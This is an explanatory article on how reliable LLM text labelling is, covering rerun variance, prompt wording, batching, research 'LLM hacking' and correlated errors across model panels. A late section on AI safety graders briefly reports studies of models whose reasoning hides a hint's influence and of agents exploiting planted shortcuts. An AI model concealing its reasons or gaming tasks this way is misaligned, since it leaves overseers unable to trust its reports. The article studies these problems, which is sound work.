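In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 label each Polish text three times for 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "ironic", "offensive" and "inspiring". The prompt defined none of them. Agreement on flags, calculated as in the example of A and B, averaged 0.925 between runs. Agreement between two people who checked a sample of the labels, also without definitions, was only 0.791. Rarer labels were less consistent across runs, though rarity by itself lowers such scores.

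Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, ran five open models five times at temperature zero to classify websites by country, subject and whether they were governmental. The standard deviation of the models' performance scores never exceeded 0.008. Individual labels may have changed more than these scores suggest, because accuracy stays the same when one label changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right.

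*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics*, a 2026 survey of robotics research, ran DeepSeek-V3 200 times on each of two papers to identify which of the United Nations' sustainability goals had motivated the work. The model consistently found none in a paper on the mathematics of mechanical linkages, and consistently linked a paper on placing sensors in forests to the goals for climate action and life on land. But each goal has narrower targets, and the model linked the forest paper to the target on national climate policy in only about half of the runs. The forest paper mentions climate change as a reason for the work but is about sensors, so competent readers could also disagree about that target.

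Two papers are too few to estimate a typical flip rate, and no study gives one for "related to DEI". Even a low rate matters when a model labels many documents. If ChatGPT's mean flip rate on the 1,162 NEH descriptions was 2%, about 23 of them got a label that would have changed on most reruns.

### Majority voting over runs

The usual remedy is to run the model several times and keep the most common label. If a document has a 90% chance of being labeled "Yes" in one run, the majority label from five runs will be "Yes" 99% of the time. Each run needs a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The temperature also has to be above zero, because at zero the five runs will mostly repeat the same answer.

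Taking a majority vote over several runs does little to stabilize close calls. When the chance of "Yes" is 0.55, a majority of five runs returns "Yes" only 59% of the time, and two separate five-run votes disagree 48% of the time, almost as often as two single runs. Raising the 59% to 99% would take more than 500 runs. Yagubyan found that, on average, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Easy comparisons needed only three runs, while even 50 were not enough for the hard ones.

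Even 500 runs would show only that this model, with this prompt, is slightly more likely than not to answer "Yes", not whether the definition covers the document. The split is more useful than the winning label, because an operator can send documents with divided votes to a human reader. With five runs, about 93% of documents that have a 0.55 chance of a "Yes" on each run will produce a divided vote. So will 41% of those with a 0.9 chance, so the operator may prefer to review only 3–2 splits if readers are scarce.

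Taking the majority label from several runs can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If a model wrongly flags a document in 90% of runs, the majority of five runs will wrongly flag it 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from voting. The majority of ten runs was more accurate than a single run in only 6 of 32 combinations of model and prompt on the recommendation task, and in 8 of 32 on the rating task. The average gain was below 0.3 percentage points on both tasks.

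### Self-consistency as a sign of correctness

Some operators treat self-consistency, or how often a model gives a document the same label across runs, as a measure of confidence. They accept labels that nearly every run returns and check the others. This works only if consistent labels are usually correct.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, used exam questions with known answers to test whether a model that answers consistently is more likely to be correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course had three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family answer science and mathematics questions 50 times each, producing 265,000 answers. Self-consistency predicted whether the most common answer was correct, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt and the exam.

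Agreement among answers was a weak sign of correctness for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. On the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate, so an operator who relied on agreement would have accepted more errors from it. Ding also found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions in the multiple-choice list.

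Models can be consistently wrong when they label documents, as they can when they answer exam questions. With one of its prompts, Llama 3.3 gave each sampled article the same rating in all ten runs but matched the experts 28% of the time. Guessing among the three ratings would have matched about a third. The two tasks do differ, and with only two labels, even random answers will agree at least half the time.

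Self-consistency is therefore more useful for finding doubtful labels than for approving the rest. If the label changes between runs, the model has no settled answer, but the model may also repeat the same misreading in every run. Even if ChatGPT flagged the Boston Pops tapes in all 50 of 50 runs, that agreement would not justify the flag.

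## How prompt wording and other settings change the labels

Fox asked ChatGPT whether each grant description related "at all" to DEI. "Is this connected in any way to DEI?" means the same thing, so a good labeller should give every grant the same label under either wording. "Is this a DEI project?" is a stricter question, so a good labeller should flag fewer grants. Labels that change between paraphrases are a sign of unreliability, but they should change when the question sets a different standard. An operator who dislikes the result then has to choose the standard more carefully.

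### Words that set the threshold

An invented grant description reads, "A county library will record interviews with retired cannery workers, many of them Filipino immigrants, and publish the recordings with a guide for teachers."

| Question | Reasonable label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this relate at all to DEI? | Yes | Many of the interviewees belong to an ethnic minority |
| Is this mainly about DEI? | No | It is mainly about work in the canneries |
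| Does this promote DEI? | Borderline | The recordings add immigrants' memories to the archive, but the description gives no such aim |

Switching from "mainly about" to "promotes" changes which documents get flagged as well as how many, because the phrases differ in more than strictness. A report attacking university diversity offices is mainly about DEI without promoting it, while a physics camp that reserves places for girls arguably promotes DEI but is mainly about physics.

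If ChatGPT had flagged the library grant, it would have answered Fox's question correctly. The mistake would have been Fox's threshold, because "promotes" is closer to the executive order's wording than the wording Fox used.

Recent models respond to differences between definitions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under rival published definitions of six concepts, including protest and terrorism. One text described about a dozen people demonstrating outside a high school. All three models labelled it a protest under a definition that required at least three participants, but not under one that required at least 50.

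They also compared two editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition of protest. The 2024 edition is stricter than the 2021 one and no longer covers pickets by striking workers. Among 3,249 texts, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way. A stricter definition should remove "include" labels and add almost none, so this is close to what a careful human reader would do.

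### Measuring agreement across paraphrases

Barrie and colleagues developed the Prompt Stability Score, which uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure two kinds of agreement. The operator first runs one prompt 30 times on the same documents and calculates alpha across the runs. A paraphrasing program then rewrites the prompt ten times, and the operator calculates alpha across the ten versions. The instructions about the answer format stay the same, so only the wording of the question varies.

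The paraphrasing program has its own temperature setting. At low temperatures it produces close rewordings, and at high temperatures the prompts change meaning or become garbled. If alpha drops among the close rewordings, the labels depend on incidental choices of wording. A drop at high temperatures is little evidence of this, because those prompts no longer describe the same task.

Barrie and colleagues tested twelve tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5, an old model. Labels mostly agreed well across repeated runs of one prompt, but were less consistent across paraphrases. Even with fairly close rewordings, agreement (alpha) fell below 0.8 or varied widely when the model judged the tone of news articles, whether tweets supported Trump, or which issue a survey respondent considered most important. Agreement was also unstable when the model used a profile that omitted party and ideology to guess whether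 a voter chose Biden or Trump.

These tasks failed for different reasons. When Barrie and colleagues removed replies in the wrong format, agreement on the survey responses rose sharply, so most of that instability came from malformed answers. The same filter barely helped with the voter profiles, which didn't contain enough information. An operator can run the test cheaply on a small sample, because 2% of the documents was enough to show the basic pattern for most tasks.

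Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a simpler measure called Inter-Prompt Reliability. Liu calculates the share of documents that get the same label from both prompts in each pair, then reports the average and spread over all pairs. Liu wrote 20 rewordings for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and ran two small models at temperature zero.

The first task was to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a place. Depending on the prompt's wording, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting".

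In the second task, the models rated the truthfulness of 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale, and their scores hardly changed with the wording of the prompt. Liu concludes that tasks that rely on factual knowledge are more stable than interpretive ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the scores included partial credit for near misses, which hid many changed labels. Pairs of prompts produced identical labels for only 46% to 71% of the claims. GPT-4o mini's average agreement was 71% on the question-sorting task, which Liu considers less stable.

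Liu's measure also makes no correction for chance, so alpha is the better choice when a label is rare or very common.

One remedy is to take a majority vote across several paraphrases of the prompt. With GPT-4o mini, average agreement on the question-sorting task rose from 0.71 between single prompts to 0.95 between ten-prompt votes. Some of that gain may be artificial if the votes shared prompts from the same pool of 20. Unlike voting across repeated runs, voting across paraphrases works at temperature zero, but every paraphrase has to set the same threshold for applying the label. A vote among "relates to", "is mainly about" and "promotes" yields a label that matches none of those definitions.

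### Paraphrase effects in newer models

Mamaev and colleagues use the term "paraphrase floor" for the share of labels that change between two wordings of the same definition. For the concept of protest, the floor was 5.6% with Gemma, 8.7% with Qwen and 12.0% with Sonnet, while swapping one definition for another changed 39.5% to 47.1% of labels. For every concept and model, swapping definitions changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as paraphrasing did. The protest figures are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary collection, because the researchers deliberately included disputed cases. If a paraphrase of Fox's prompt had changed 6% to 12% of the labels, about 70 to 140 of the 1,162 NEH descriptions would have been labeled differently.

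Some of the label changes that seem to come from paraphrasing a prompt can be ordinary variation between runs. When Mamaev and colleagues repeated an identical prompt on a small sample, Sonnet changed 5.0% of its protest labels and 12.2% of its assassination labels. Paraphrasing the assassination definition changed 12.1% of the assassination labels, so the new wording had no detectable effect. An operator therefore needs to know how much labels vary between identical runs before attributing changes to the wording.

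Other recent tests have found effects of a similar size or larger. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Under three paraphrases of the prompt, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels stayed the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared kinds of rewording. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance, but turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points and rearranging clauses moved them by up to 28.

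The documents whose labels change are often those that people also find difficult. Nakamura and colleagues gave seven open models 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or omitting parts such as the classification rules or the instruction to reason step by step. In the studies where human coders agreed relatively well, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen versions for about 4% of the texts on which all the humans agreed and about 17% of the texts on which they disagreed. All the models except Mistral 7B showed this pattern. Running a few versions of a prompt is therefore a cheap way to find documents that a person should read.

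### Yes, no or unclear

Fox's prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so a doubtful answer looked the same as a confident one. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models a third option, "indeterminate", for texts that lacked a fact the definition required, such as the size of a crowd. Under one protest definition, Gemma included 9.1% of the texts and called 63.2% indeterminate. An operator who needed yes-or-no labels could include anywhere from 9% of the texts, by excluding every indeterminate one, to 72%, by including them all.

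Offering an extra option also changes the answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the permitted answers to exam-style questions. On one set, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose "Unknown" 38.6% of the time and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%, so it must have chosen it for many questions that it could answer. Models also chose the extra option when it was a random word, which suggests that they chose it partly because it was there.

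If the accuracy figure counts every "Unknown" as an error, Gemini answered about 88% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with its original 76.5%. Using "Unclear" labels to pick documents for human review is therefore reasonable, but the number of these labels is a poor estimate of how many documents are really unclear.

A model can be unsure because the document lacks information or because the definition doesn't settle the case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, used separate answers for "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". This distinction would be useful in a grant review. If it's unclear from a description whom a museum programme is for, someone can look up the full application. But the library grant is borderline because "promotes DEI" is vague, so only a clearer definition would help.

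### Reasons, length limits and batches

Since an explanation written after the label can't influence it, asking for the reasons first might seem an easy way to improve the labels, but the gain is small and unreliable. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested both orders on a fact-checking task with three small models:

| Model | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, reasons first |
|---|---|---|
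| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

LLaDA fills in its whole reply over many steps instead of writing from left to right, so the researchers could see when it settled on a label. It did so within the first few steps and then filled in the reasons, even when the label was supposed to come last. Putting the reasons first therefore doesn't guarantee that the label depends on them. The order probably matters even less for models that do hidden reasoning before they reply.

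Asking for reasons first also risks losing the label, because a length limit can cut off the reply before the label appears. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, software could not read about 24% of free-form verdicts. These failures almost disappeared when the researchers required a fixed structure with a separate verdict field, which still came after the reasons. If a program treats an unreadable reply as a "No", such failures artificially lower the flag rate. Fox's limit of 120 characters could not cut off a label at the start of the reply, though it left little room for an explanation.

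*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) collected 362,928 labels from three older models, using 16 prompt designs per task. Asking for a numerical score instead of a category made most models less accurate and less likely to follow the requested format. Many other effects depended on the model, so prompting advice based on one model may not apply to another.

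Some operators save money by sending several documents in one prompt, but then the labels can depend on each other. Mamaev and colleagues sent Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time. Under one definition of fake news, the model marked every text in four of the twelve batches as indeterminate and every text in the other eight as excluded. When they resubmitted one of those four batches, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". The texts were single sentences without the facts that the definition required, so this was an unusually bad case.

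In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) found that batching changed the labels on an easier task. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was human-written or AI-generated. The model labelled none as AI-generated when it saw them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it saw them in batches of ten.

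### How configurations change research conclusions

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the choice of model and prompt leads to the wrong conclusion in such comparisons. The paper calls this "LLM hacking", whether it is deliberate or accidental.

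The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. They ran every test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a model's result as wrong if it led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

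The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, which is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o's labels, tests found a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that the human labels showed. The smallest models had an average error rate of about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. For some models, the rate was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology.

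A few wrong labels can push a comparison across the threshold of statistical significance, so the 31% does not mean that 31% of documents were mislabelled. Error rates approached 70% for results near that threshold. On one task, models had a hacking risk of 16% despite an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96%. The study also treated human labels as correct and dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so it provides little evidence about borderline documents.

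Deliberately manipulating the results was much easier. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Some combination could hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses.

### Why prompts explain so little of the risk

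Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in hacking risk. This is compatible with the finding that a researcher can get almost any result by choosing among models and prompts, because the two results measure different things.

The "less than 1%" figure comes from a regression that predicted when a wrong conclusion would occur. The regression included only two features of the prompt, whether it contained worked examples and whether it was detailed or brief, and did not test the effect of different paraphrases. It explained only 15.4% of the variation, so individual wordings could account for some of the rest. It also included label accuracy as a separate factor, so any benefit a better prompt had through accuracy would count as an effect of accuracy, not of the prompt.

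Rewording a prompt can also change many individual conclusions without changing the average risk of a wrong one. Suppose two paraphrases each lead to wrong conclusions for 30 of 100 hypotheses. Knowing which paraphrase a researcher used doesn't help predict an error, so prompt choice explains none of the variance in errors. But if the paraphrases fail on entirely different hypotheses, a researcher who can pick either one for each hypothesis can get a wrong conclusion for 60 of the 100.

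The 94.4% also depends on the number of attempts. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the usual rate in statistical testing, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time. The combinations were not independent, because they all labelled the same texts, but the calculation shows why trying many configurations is so dangerous even when each one is fairly good. The 94.4% therefore does not show what someone could do with a few paraphrases and a single model.

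### Human labels and other remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, which differed in how they chose texts for human labelling, used those labels and selected a model. Discarding the model's labels and using only 100 human ones worked surprisingly well, with a false-positive rate of around 10%. The rate was 30% to 38% when the researchers used model labels for the whole collection or replaced just a sample of them with human ones.

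A low false-positive rate is easier to achieve with a method that rarely finds anything. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time but missed 93% of the real differences. A sample of 100 human labels will also miss many small differences, so this result is a reason to distrust uncorrected model labels but doesn't show that 100 human labels are enough. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%.

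Statistical corrections that use human labels to adjust for the model's errors cut false positives to about the usual 5%, but increased the share of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with an uncorrected mixture. Testing all the models on a human-labelled sample and picking the best one reduced the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Tests on newer models

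The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now old, so the 31% may not hold for current ones. In the closest retest, Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, from GPT-5 Chat to Claude Opus 4.8. They chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models labeled the peer reviews from 2020, where any "AI-generated" label is presumably wrong. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day was lower in calories about half the time.

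The researchers counted a hack as successful if a configuration led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. By this standard, 23 review hacks and 44 diary hacks succeeded on models that had a usable successor. About 73% of these hacks failed when the same configuration was used on the next model released.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems. With 100 pairs, guessing alone reaches 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to recur about 69% of the time anyway. A conventional significance test would have required 59%, which only two of about 180 usable combinations reached. The peer reviews are a better test because a correct result of zero can be explained without guessing. On the five newest models, no configuration reached even 3%. This suggests that newer models are harder to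 manipulate on a simple task, but neither task involves a loose category like "harassment".

Thomas and colleagues propose a safeguard based on the failure of prompt hacks to carry over from one model to another. The researcher registers the prompt, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. The median wait for such a model would have been about ten days. This protects against wordings that happen to suit one model, but not against a slanted threshold, because "relates at all to DEI" should flag more grants than "promotes DEI" on any model that follows the question.

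## Agreement between different models, and why it can mislead

An operator who distrusts ChatGPT's flags could give the same 1,162 grant descriptions to another company's model. If that model also flags the Boston Pops tapes, the flag looks more credible. But the agreement is weaker evidence if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, and several studies have found that different models often do.

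### Why models label the same documents differently

Companies train their models on different text and then adjust the models' behaviour in different ways, so two models may interpret "harassment" slightly differently. They may also rank documents in the same order of seriousness but have different thresholds for flagging them.

A study of seven models shows how much thresholds can differ even when every model gets the same codebook. In *Position*, a paper about research into the inner workings of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) collected 186 claims from 50 research papers. Each model rated the strength of each claim's evidence and wording from 1 (a correlation) to 3 (a full account of the mechanism). A claim counted as an overclaim if its wording was stronger than its evidence.

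| Model | Average evidence rating | Average wording rating | Overclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.75 | 2.17 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.69 | 2.22 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.62 | 2.12 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.73 | 2.40 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.78 | 2.54 | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.77 | 2.56 | 65.6% |

The models rated the evidence similarly, but the three that found the most overclaims rated the wording higher than the others did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for evidence and 0.56 for wording, even though the codebook listed typical phrases for each wording level. All seven models agreed on whether a claim was an overclaim for only 48% of claims. Their confidence ratings barely agreed (alpha 0.11), and Gemini gave nearly every claim the top score, so an operator can't use one confidence cut-off for several models.

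Results also varied with how the model was used. Claude Opus 4.5 found overclaims in 53.5% of cases when it worked interactively with human oversight, and in 41.9% when it received one fixed prompt per claim.

Safety training can also raise or lower a model's threshold for flagging content. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky to test models that read both text and images. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 Scout that Meta trained further to detect unsafe content. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it flagged 55% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had moderated, while the original Llama flagged 92%. Shieldstral, a safety-trained version of a Mistral model, flagged more than the original did, at 34% of randomly chosen posts compared with 10%. Human labellers flagged 2.7%.

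A model's threshold may also depend on whom a document is about. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) varied the group named in otherwise identical hateful sentences. Two models missed the sentences about women more often than those about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Models with the same overall flag rate can therefore differ in how they treat particular groups.

### Different readings of one policy

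Majumdar and colleagues also gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 all 177 rules of their version of Bluesky's policy and asked each model to cite the rules behind its labels. When the two models chose the same label, they cited rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58.

For example, both models flagged a crude post about Christ, but Gemma labelled it "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of its language. On other posts, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited an exception and labelled them safe.

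This pattern is weak evidence of different reasoning, since a model that has chosen "rude" will naturally cite the rule about rudeness. The human check is more informative. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision on each disputed post, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27), so many of these posts were probably borderline under the policy.

### How shared errors affect agreement

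Suppose two models each label 80% of documents correctly on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of documents (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When both are wrong, they give the same answer because there is only one wrong answer, so they agree on 68% of documents in total. About 94% of the agreed labels are correct (64 / 68), so agreement is useful evidence here.

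If two models each label 80% of documents correctly and make exactly the same errors, they agree on every document, but 20% of the agreed labels are wrong. Comparing the two models' labels doesn't help find those errors.

Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. The same formula gives the share of documents that both models label wrongly:

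P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Documents both label wrongly | Agreement | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 84% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

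For two models of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the less trustworthy their agreed labels are. An operator without reference labels can measure only the agreement rate. A rate of 84% could also come from two models that make independent errors and are each right 91% of the time, in which case only about 1% of the agreed labels would be wrong, rather than 14%.

### Why models make the same mistakes

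Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same associations between words. In a sweep they also get the same prompt and the same incomplete documents. For example, the word "inclusive" in the whaling museum's description could mislead all of them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

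Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Operators who pick the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Ding used a stricter baseline that accounted for how often each model chose each answer. In this exploratory check, GPT and Claude models still shared wrong answers more often than expected, but only in the two smaller sizes tested.

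Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a looser task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. The researchers made those human ratings themselves and acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, so some of the shared differences may be defensible.

### Three models and a tutoring codebook

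Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, provide the clearest example of models agreeing with each other more than with people. They used transcripts from an online maths tutoring service in which a student had given a wrong or incomplete answer. The task was to identify what had gone wrong:

- uncertainty, such as "I don't know"
- misattribution, where the student uses numbers from another problem
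- operator selection, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a conceptual gap, meaning a mistaken mathematical idea
- a procedural slip, meaning the right method with an error in carrying it out

A sixth label, "not applicable", covered extracts with too little information for a diagnosis. The codebook set the order for checking the labels, and the first match counted.

The researchers refined the codebook and prompt over about ten rounds, using 330 extracts that they kept out of the final test. Two people then separately labelled 100 new extracts. They disagreed on 29 (kappa 0.588) and settled those by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same extracts using the full codebook and 17 worked examples. Each model's label was the majority label from three runs.

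| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 0.781 |
| GPT and Claude | 0.770 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.755 |
| Gemini and the settled human labels | 0.597 |
| Claude and the settled human labels | 0.559 |
| GPT and the settled human labels | 0.524 |
| The two humans before discussion | 0.588 |

A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, lower than Gemini's alone. A newer Gemini model with the maximum reasoning setting reached 0.594, so more reasoning did not help either.

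The models mostly erred in the same direction. Whatever the correct label was, their most common wrong answer was "conceptual gap". They gave that label to 61% of the procedural slips, which could lead a tutor to reteach an idea the student already understands.

The models also left fewer extracts undiagnosed than the humans did. Each model marked only 9 or 10 of the 100 extracts "not applicable", compared with 21 in the human labels. In one extract, a student divided 6 by 2 correctly and began another step before the recording became unclear. The humans did not diagnose the mistake because the final answer was missing, but all three models labelled it a conceptual gap.

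The study is too small to give precise error rates. It had only six procedural slips, so the 61% is 11 of 18 labels from the three models. The researchers also deliberately chose extracts that were hard to tell apart, all from one tutoring service. Agreement with the human labels might be higher on an ordinary sample.

The human labels are an imperfect standard too, since 29 of them needed discussion. Some of the models' "errors" on those extracts may be reasonable readings. Taking the majority of three runs probably also raised agreement among the models a little, while each human read each extract only once. Neither point explains why no model used the codebook's label for missing information on the unclear recording.

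### Panels of models

Some operators collect labels from a panel of models and use the majority label. This helps a great deal if the models' errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers.

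The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

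The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Panels can still be useful to an operator who has no reference labels and so can't tell which model is best. Kohli notes that earlier research in favour of panels compared them with the average model, which is easier to beat than the best one.

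Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Ambiguous sentences are not the main explanation for these errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of the human readers agreed. Ambiguity may explain some of the errors, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the readers were divided. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

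Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest. Gorbett and colleagues found the same problem when they trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

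Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't detect the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

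### Graders in AI safety research

AI safety researchers often use one model to grade another's behaviour, for example to count how often it cheats or hides the reasons for an answer. These categories are also loosely defined, and the choice of grader can change the published result.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three graders on the same 10,276 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. In each case, a misleading hint had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The graders judged whether the reasoning was "faithful", meaning it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer.

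| Grader | Reasoning graded as faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, with a vote of three models on cases it missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The gap was largest for hints in which someone suggested an answer. The search with the three-model vote counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. For example, the reasoning might mention that a professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and also arrive at B. The text search counts the mention as an acknowledgement. Sonnet treated such a mention as incidental, because the reasoning presented the chemistry as the basis for the answer.

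For these hints, the graders disagree almost entirely because their thresholds differ. Sonnet accepted 1,097 cases, and the more lenient grader accepted 1,095 of those plus another 883. Kappa was only 0.06 despite this overlap. For hints hidden in a question's metadata, each grader accepted many cases that the other rejected, so a stricter threshold can't explain all of the disagreement.

The choice of grader also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the lenient grader and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study of the same models, uses Sonnet's figures as its main results because they are more conservative. That is reasonable, but a reader who saw only those figures would not know that another defensible grader ranked the models differently. Young had no human labels, so the study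 can't show which grader was closest to the intended meaning.

Graders agree much more closely on some behaviours. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had a Claude model and a GPT model judge whether AI agents had exploited them. The two judges agreed on 92% to 98% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.96. A planted shortcut gives the judges something specific to look for, which probably makes the label easier to apply than "faithful". Both judges could still have missed the same cases.

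### What disagreement proves

If two models give a document different yes-or-no labels and the definition settles the case, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of documents on which they disagree. In the study of research claims, Mistral Large labelled 122 claims as overclaims and DeepSeek V3 labelled 64, so they disagreed on at least 58. If the codebook settles every claim, at least one of the models was wrong on 29 or more. Agreement doesn't allow a similar calculation, because two models that agree can both be right or both be wrong.

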